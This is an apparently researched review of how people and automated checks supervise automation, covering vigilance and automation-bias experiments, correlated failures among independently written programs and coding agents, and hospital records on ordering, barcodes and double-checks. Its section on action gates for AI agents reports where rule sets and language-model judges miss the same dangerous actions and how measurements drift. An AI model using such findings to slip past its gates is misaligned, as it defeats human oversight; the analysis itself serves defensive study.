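Many of these experiments test ideas from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, mainly about industrial plants run from control rooms. She argued that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

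Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, as nobody did at Buncefield. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and takes more into account than a person can, even a fully attentive supervisor can't check them one by one as they happen, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

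Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over just when something unusual is happening. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

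Her paper argues from earlier studies and plant experience, not from an experiment. It leads to the predictions that people will miss the failures of a machine that usually works, and that they will take over badly when they are out of practice. Experimenters have tested the first prediction much more thoroughly than the second, because volunteers can lose interest in a gauge within an hour, while skills take far longer to fade.

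### Reliability that never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of them in more detail. In that experiment, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. The program corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

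| Group | Faults the program caught, per ten minutes | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

The group whose program had constant reliability and the group whose program had variable reliability did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later period. After 40 minutes, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the faults the program missed, while the constant-reliability group caught far fewer. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not do as well as the other group.

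The two constant groups did not differ significantly in how closely they monitored the program, although one group's program missed seven faults in 16 and the other's missed two. With about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that people stopped checking because the program's performance was predictable, even when it was poor.

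The participants had been told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they may have neglected the gauges partly out of obedience rather than complacency. The instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, though, because everyone had the same ones and the people who caught more faults did not do significantly worse with the joystick.

Complacency also depended on having something else to do. When watching the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This seems to contradict Bainbridge, but she was concerned with operators who watch for something that may not happen for months, while these sessions lasted half an hour and the program missed several faults in each.

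### Waiting for a cue, and following a wrong one

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues at NASA measured both forms of automation bias: waiting for a cue and following a wrong one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. The students tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map.

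Half the students had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by looking at another part of the same screen.

| | With the aid | Without it |
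|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | None given |

The six silent events are the best evidence that the aid caused the inattention, because both groups faced the same events with the same information on the gauges and the map. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, about 14 times the 3% missed by students without it. Only one student followed none of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

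The aid still improved overall performance. Its users responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events, but to about six fewer of the events that the aid missed or gave wrong instructions for. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on the second kind of event is more than about 1.8 times as serious as one on the first. An organisation that counts only total errors would keep the aid even then, and might never discover the harm.

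The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They were about equally pessimistic about its instructions, but still followed them when they were wrong. Students who saw the aid as relieving them of responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds. Warning people that a system is imperfect may therefore do little by itself, because they can believe the warning and still leave the checking to the machine.

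### More automation, worse recovery

The experiments described so far compare a few versions of one machine. Researchers have also asked whether the problems worsen as a machine takes over more of a task. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and at each stage it can leave more or less to the person. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages, or a larger share of any stage.

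In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They call its main result the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance when it failed.

The table shows rank correlations. A value of +1 would mean that every step up in automation raised the quantity, and −1 would mean that every step lowered it.

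| Quantity | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analyse information with machines that also select the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. People who still have to choose the action probably stay more aware of the situation. A designer who worries about failures therefore has reason to build a machine that displays its analysis and leaves the decision to the person, even though routine work will suffer somewhat.

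These numbers are imprecise. Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the conditions and whether the differences were statistically significant. It counted any non-significant difference as a tie, which may hide real effects in small experiments. The −0.90 comes from six experiments at most. Results also varied a good deal between experiments, and several found no loss when people took over.

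### Would professionals do better?

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The findings may therefore be weak evidence about trained people who do a job for years and know that lives depend on it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They later analysed a study of professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulation, where a computer helped the crews run test procedures on a pressure relief system. They found no trade-off, as crews with more automation did not handle faults significantly worse and had better awareness on the measure used. They concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

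Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in the plant, typically a valve that did not close, and that the computer never failed. The computer was there to help with just such faults, so there was little reason to expect more help to make the crews worse at dealing with them. The study also did not measure routine performance, had only eight crews in each condition, and tested awareness by whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what those readings were. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the model.

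The objection about the computer seems enough to show that the study does not refute the model. But it leaves the model without support from this kind of workplace, and Wickens and colleagues, who are defending their own theory, accept that it is still an open question whether the theory applies to complex real settings.

Evidence on automation bias among professionals is stronger. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios where they could miss an event or follow a wrong cue, and the pilots made such errors too. Some also remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there. These false memories are a reason to be careful with interviews after an accident, and with any form on which reviewers confirm that they have checked something. The people who ticked "yes" for the time-out in the second knee case may have believed their answer was true.

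Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists less accurate in reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. The least experienced were the most likely to follow its suggestions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments in 2024, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A person may still be worth having as a safeguard, because a reviewer who wrongly overrules the machine on several harmless cases but stops one dangerous action lowers the pair's accuracy and may prevent the only serious accident.

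Laboratory tasks may understate the problem because they are short. To see enough failures within a few hours, researchers used aids that failed on between 6% and 44% of events. A system at work may fail once in many thousands of actions, which gives its supervisor much less reason to stay alert. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%. The experiments could also overstate the problem, since a student who misses a gauge loses nothing. The errors by pilots and radiologists show that professional training doesn't remove automation bias, but not that the bias is equally common in real cockpits and hospitals.

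The laboratory evidence is weakest on the decay of skill. Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people do a task manually, give it to the computer for ten minutes, then take it back, four times in all, and found no significant loss when people resumed control. That is reassuring about short breaks, but Bainbridge was writing about people who monitor a process for years. Hospitals provide a better test of deskilling because doctors there have used automated aids for months at a time.

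### What restores checking

Organisations usually respond to a missed error by telling people to be more careful or by adding a second person. In the experiments, such measures did surprisingly little:

| Measure | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the machine's reliability every ten minutes | 24 adults | More than 80% of its failures caught after 40 minutes; far fewer with constant reliability |
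| Explaining both forms of automation bias | 144 students | Followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training; no effect on missed events |
| Ordering people to verify every instruction | The same students | No significant effect |
| Showing the word "Verify" with every instruction | The same students | No significant effect |
| Adding a second crew member | The same students | No significant effect |
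| Making people accountable for their performance | Pilots | No significant effect |

The second to fifth rows come from another experiment by Skitka, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events on which the aid was silent, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of these events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, so the pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind.

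The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second person with no other duties might have helped more. But real co-pilots have other duties too, and a NASA simulation with two-person crews of professional pilots also found automation bias, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. Sagan's worry that people make less effort when somebody else is also checking seems to apply here, with the machine as another check that both crew members can rely on.

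Explaining the errors helped, but students who had just heard that people tend to follow wrong instructions still followed 43% of them. The explanation may have worked better for wrong instructions than for missed events because an instruction gives people an occasion to check, while nothing reminds them to check when the aid is silent.

The evidence on accountability is less clear. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable did no better than the rest, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Employers can't do much with the finding, since making pilots accountable didn't improve their performance.

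Varying the automation's reliability had the largest effect, but no one would deliberately make a working safety system less reliable to keep its supervisor alert. It is more practical to vary the person's tasks, for instance by handing some of the work back at irregular times. The experiment with ten-minute handovers described above suggests that this need not disrupt the work, but it did not test whether this improves checking.

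**Seeded test errors** are mistakes that an organisation plants among the machine's real output and removes before they can do harm. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect if people cannot tell them from real ones. In the gauge experiment, people who had seven failures to catch every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people who had two, so planting more errors at a steady rate may achieve little. An irregular schedule looks more promising. However, those participants had no clear signal when they missed a fault, whereas a seeded test can show people exactly what they missed. It also measures the checker's miss rate, which an organisation needs to know even if the test doesn't improve it.

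**Judging before seeing the machine's answer** addresses the cause more directly. The reviewer records a decision, then sees the machine's and must resolve any disagreement. The argument for this is partly about probability, because a person who has already read the machine's answer is no longer an independent check on it. Skitka's first experiment supports the method indirectly, since students who had to find the events themselves missed very few of the six that the aid's users often missed. But the method requires much of the work that the machine was meant to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. The method therefore suits only a small number of consequential decisions that a person can make unaided.

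**Practice without automation** is Bainbridge's own remedy. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that isn't possible. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick reactions. No simulator can reproduce unforeseen faults, so operators should practise general strategies for diagnosing faults as well as set responses. A reliable system is therefore expensive to supervise, because operators who rarely deal with alarms have to get all their practice from training.

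## Experiments on whether automated checks fail together

In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce the mistakes that came from relying on an automated aid. A second automated check looks more promising because software doesn't get bored or become less careful when another check is present, but it may still fail on the same cases as the first. Experimenters can measure how often this happens by running many programs, or many checks, on the same inputs.

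### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee analysed N-version programming, in which several versions of a program vote on the answer. By the mid-1980s Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control points and signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be. One suggested buying versions by mail from hobbyists. These advocates assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail together.

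In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a statistical test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks whether 15 conditions hold (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Before the students began, the researchers corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

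The students had instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the reference.

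Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99% of the time.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If the programs have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

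The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum of each program's failure rate multiplied by the success rates of the other 26. The probability that at least two fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The test result implies that about 126 of the million inputs would have caused this if failures were independent, but 1,255 did. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

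All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they don't seem to come from shared teaching. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them either. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

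Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led group had found the same lack of independence in 20 programs it had developed by a method close to the critics' own. They also pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail together. Many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Counting identical faults, as the critics had done, therefore doesn't show how often programs fail together.

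The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. In their reply, they report that single programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, compared with about 40 for majority votes of three.

### The same experiment with coding agents

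N-version programming remained rare partly because it meant paying several teams to do the same job. Coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, make extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs. Their 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language produced 48 programs that passed the entry test.

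| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures in votes of three | about 40 | 131 |

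The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but votes among three agents' programs failed about three times as often as votes among three students' programs. The comparison is rough because the two teams generated their random inputs separately, but it suggests that the students' mistakes were more varied and so easier to outvote.

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one, so a program may report that the points don't fit when they do. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

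Ron and colleagues say in their summary that many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In their detailed analysis, they identify an ambiguity in only two conditions, both about angles. The circle error was simply a mistake, so a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

The published counts are consistent with a group of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. On one of these inputs, a randomly chosen program fails 38% of the time and a vote of three fails 31% of the time, so voting hardly helps. Much of the fall in average failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for votes of three, is due to one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would average 173 failures and votes of three roughly 135.

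The improvement is still useful, because a developer may not know which program is the bad one, and no vote of three failed on more than 419 inputs. Also, 68% of the votes had no failures at all, compared with 56% of the single programs. But each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, and all the programs were written for the same problem. The specification has also been public for decades, so some of the models may have been trained on discussions of it.

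### Voting among language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a wider range of problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they gave twelve language models 224 problems of the kind found in programming contests. The models wrote solutions in five programming languages and in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed a few basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

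On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. These calculations treat all tests of one kind as equally hard, so some of the excess may reflect difficult tests, but shared failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Nogueira and colleagues call a solution reliable if it passes every test for its problem. By this standard, the average solution had a reliability of 0.88. Voting among three solutions raised it to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. The five-solution vote achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, which implies that reliability would have reached about 0.95 if failures had been independent.

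The source of the five solutions mattered most:

| What the five versions had in common | Share of the possible improvement, all the same | Share of the possible improvement, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model to be more creative is therefore a poor substitute for using another model. However, no mixed group was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the combined votes of the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A developer who already knows which model is best may do better to use it alone.

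The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most shared the same basic mistake of using only totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, and not how the values were arranged. Two checks can therefore disagree on many tests and still share a weakness, so a small set of tests can't reliably show whether they are independent.

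It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Goel and colleagues (2025), as Ghanem summarises their work, measured how often models make the same mistakes after allowing for agreement by chance. They found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study made errors less similar to those of the others. This may be because most of the others were weaker and made simple mistakes that the strong models avoided. Pairs of strong models still achieved only a moderate share of the improvement that would be possible if their errors were independent. The study left out the largest models, so it can't show whether the errors of the most capable systems are converging.

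Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that every model made broadly the same errors. Verification standards often require organisational independence, such as having a separate company check the work. But two companies with separate staff and budgets may license the same model, or use different models trained on the same public code.

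### Gates on an agent's actions

Action gates check an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. They work more like the layers in the Swiss cheese model than like voting programs, most of which have to be right, because one gate can stop an action that all the others would allow. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often such gates miss the same action.

The study used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which a gate ought to block. One gate was a set of 174 rules that look for particular patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges, which read the action and return a verdict. Here are one pair of each kind:

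| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Adding the rules to a judge reduced its misses from 59 to 7, while adding a second judge reduced them only to 29. Adding a third judge from the same company reduced them to 26. The rules alone had a slightly higher miss rate than the second judge alone, so choosing between them on that basis would have meant adding the judge, which helped less.

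Yang converts these results into a number of **multiplication-equivalent layers**. This is the number of independent layers, each with the typical miss rate of the real ones, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The formula is:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

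For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052:

n = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 ≈ 1.32

For the rules and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125:

n = −4.38 ÷ −2.13 ≈ 2.06

Two independent layers would score 2, while two equally good layers that always miss the same actions would score 1, since the second adds nothing. By this measure, the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer would. The score does not reflect how good the layers are. Two layers that each miss 90% of dangerous actions also score 2 if they fail independently, although together they let through 81%.

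Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Yang tested another judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of examples. Its pairings with the four original judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43, about the same as pairs from one company. Improving a gate may not improve the combination either. An additional pack of rules caught more dangerous actions than the original set, but a group of three judges had already caught all the extra ones.

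The results also depend on whether a gate's referral of an action to a person counts as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Switching between the two methods changed five of the study's conclusions. Counting referrals as catches is reasonable only if a person really examines them and can stop the action. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show how often that would happen.

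There are good reasons to be cautious about the rule layer's apparent independence. The study is a preprint by one author, who also developed the rules and the software that runs them. The author had tuned the rules on the first set of examples and added to them after failures on the second. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets, but 52.9% in a third set they were not designed for. In that third set, even if the rules and another check failed independently, the rules would catch only about half of the dangerous actions that the other check missed.

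The rules and the judge also shared only seven misses, so the score of 2.06 could easily be 1.7 or 2.5. Yang set a statistical standard for calling the layers independent, and none of the pairs that included the rules met it. The data therefore support, at most, the conclusion that the study detected no dependence. On another research team's collection of risky code, every gate missed most of the cases, and pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

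No adversary adapted to the gates during the study, so its figures apply to a fixed set of examples, not to deliberate attacks. Yang cites an experiment by Alotaibi and colleagues that did include an adapting adversary. They found correlated failures in all 15 pairs of defences they could measure, but all of those defences depended on the same underlying model.

Measurements like these can also go out of date without anyone noticing. While Yang was collecting one judge's verdicts, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the log. An organisation that measures how two gates fail together needs to record which versions it tested and repeat the measurement when either gate changes.

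### What correlation takes away from redundancy

The first three figures in the last column below follow from the published results, though the papers don't state them:

| Combination | Failure or miss rate of one | Of the combination | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, votes of three | 700 per million | 40 per million | 1 per million |
| Ron and colleagues, votes of three | 387 per million | 131 per million | 0.3 per million |
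| Nogueira and colleagues, votes of five | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Yang, two judges | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Yang, rules and a judge | 10.5% for the judge | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The combination did better than the single program or check in every row. Correlation made the benefit much harder to predict, and usually much smaller. Multiplying the failure rates would have underestimated the failures of the students' votes by a factor of more than 30, and those of the agents' votes by a factor of more than 400.

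Testing the checks together avoids this error, but only where failures are common enough to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Yang's 560 dangerous actions were too few to precisely measure even a joint miss rate near 1%.

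Correlated failures also reduce the benefit of adding more checks of the same kind. Going from three votes to five, or from two judges to three, helped very little, so an organisation with one model judge will probably gain more from a different kind of check than from another judge. That check still has to work on the actions the organisation faces, and Yang's rules often failed on the third set of examples.

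Redundancy still helps against mistakes that only one component makes, especially when nobody knows in advance which component is bad. It can also reveal that something is wrong without showing which answer is right. On the A310, a large enough disagreement between the two programs disconnected the system, and the crew could continue and land safely by other means. The Swedish railway responded to disagreement by turning its signals red. These responses work even if the programs sometimes fail together, as long as the programs disagree in enough of the dangerous cases and stopping is safe.

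A system could hold an agent's action for human review whenever two gates disagree, but each additional gate would bring its own false alarms. Yang's three judges from one company each flagged between 4 and 18 of the 379 harmless actions. If different gates flag different harmless actions, referrals increase with every gate, and the reviewer may end up with as many needless alerts as the doctors and pharmacists at UCSF.

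## Trials and field records from hospitals and airlines

Hospitals and airlines also keep records of ordinary work. Unlike accident reports, these records include a denominator, such as the number of doses, X-rays or flights. They often also allow a comparison between similar work done with and without the machine.

The simplest studies compare the months before a hospital installed a system with the months after, so they cannot separate the system's effect from that of everything else that changed. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, improved on this in a London intensive care unit by sampling errors 2, 10, 25 and 37 weeks after the change, which helps to separate early trouble from lasting effects. Colpaert, Claus and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors*, compared a paper-based unit with a computerised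 one in the same intensive care ward. Randomised trials assign the system by chance, so the groups should differ in little else.

Error rates also depend on how errors are counted. Observers on a Turkish children's ward recorded 475 errors in 1,686 doses, or 28%, according to *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors*. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found about three errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse did the checking. Carelessness probably doesn't explain a roughly hundredfold difference, so the two studies must have counted very different things. It is therefore safest to compare rates within a single study.

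### Electronic ordering

With electronic ordering, doctors enter prescriptions on a screen instead of writing them by hand. This gets rid of illegible handwriting and lets software check doses and allergies, but it can also remove a clerk who might have questioned the order.

Early results from computerized ordering were good. David Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55% at a Boston hospital. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies and found about half as many errors as with paper. Six of the studies also counted injuries from such errors and found about half as many. Thirteen of the 16 were before-and-after comparisons, but other changes are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

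Ross Koppel and colleagues seemed to contradict this in 2005, when they identified 22 ways in which one hospital's ordering system made errors more likely. Some doctors, for example, mistook the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked for recommended doses. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department* describes other new errors, including ignored notices to renew an antibiotic and wrong orders caused by inflexible forms. But Koppel's team mainly listed kinds of error and did not compare the total number of errors with the number under paper ordering, so the system could still have reduced errors overall. A more worrying possibility is that the new errors are worse, and *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* cites case studies in which the more severe errors increased.

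Two studies of electronic ordering measured deaths, which are harder to miscount than errors. Yong Han and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred to a hospital in Pittsburgh and found that their death rate rose from 2.8% in the 13 months before electronic ordering to 6.6% in the five months after. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that the death rate fell by about 20% after a children's hospital in California introduced electronic ordering.

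The difference probably lies in how the hospitals introduced their systems. Pittsburgh switched over in six days. Staff had previously ordered medicines while a sick child was still on the way, but the new software blocked orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Each order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, and the hospital had moved the intensive care unit's medicines to a central pharmacy at about the same time. A children's hospital in Seattle studied Pittsburgh's difficulties before installing software from the same company, and prepared standard sets of orders in advance. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths in the Seattle unit.

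This explanation fits the facts, but it is based on a few hospitals that differed in many other ways, and all three studies were before-and-after comparisons of deaths. Broader evidence suggests that neither Pittsburgh nor California is typical. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital* covers 54 studies of electronic records in general, of which 23 found significantly fewer deaths, 29 found no significant effect and two found significantly more deaths.

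In Pittsburgh, the main danger seems to have been late treatment rather than wrong doses. A hospital that measured only the share of wrong orders its software caught could have concluded the system was working well.

*Improving the Quality of Hospital Antibiotic Use* cites a study by Chaparro and colleagues from 2008 to 2010, in which the average ordering system for children caught 62% of medication errors and the adult system used for comparison caught 44.3%. Software like this is a useful addition to a pharmacist's review, but it would be a poor replacement because it misses so many errors.

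### Barcode scanning

Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) had observers watch nurses give medicines in a Boston hospital before and after it introduced barcode scanning. Errors unrelated to timing fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%, and potentially harmful ones roughly halved, from 3.1% to 1.6%. But scanning can't catch a wrong order, such as the one at UCSF.

The benefit depends on nurses scanning the right things at the right time. In 2008, Koppel and colleagues described 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals that used barcodes. Some nurses carried spare copies of patients' barcodes or scanned a medicine after giving it. They usually had practical reasons, such as damaged labels, flat batteries or a wristband under a sleeping patient. Nurses in one group of hospitals overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medicines they recorded.

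A spare wristband taped to a trolley undermines the check and leaves no sign in the record. The scanner matches the order to the spare, whoever is in the bed. Hospital managers who look only at the percentage of doses scanned may therefore see that figure rise while the protection gets worse. Poon's observers avoided this problem because they watched the nurses instead of relying on the scanner's log.

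### Two nurses

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 mg, isn't it?" and the second agrees. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that routine practice includes both, so a completed form doesn't show which kind of check took place.

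In a study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), observers followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on the wards of an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Of those 3,563, about 1% received an independent check, 92.5% received a primed one, and the rest received an incomplete check or none. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and the number of errors for these medicines.

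Errors were less common when the check was optional and nurses chose to do it. Nurses may ask for a check when they have a specific doubt, which gives the second person something to look for. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors with or without them. The study can't separate these explanations, and it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well such checks work.

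Simulations show in more detail how the check fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that the second nurse could still have caught, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step without noticing the error. In the other 15, they seem to have skipped that step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a test in which staff had to find planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

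The older study found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the second nurse accounts for the whole difference, that nurse missed about 71% of the errors the first had let through. A hospital would need roughly 1,200 double-checks to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

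Self-reports are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that those double-checking only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those double-checking every drug. Units with no double-check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the results may partly reflect which units look for and report errors.

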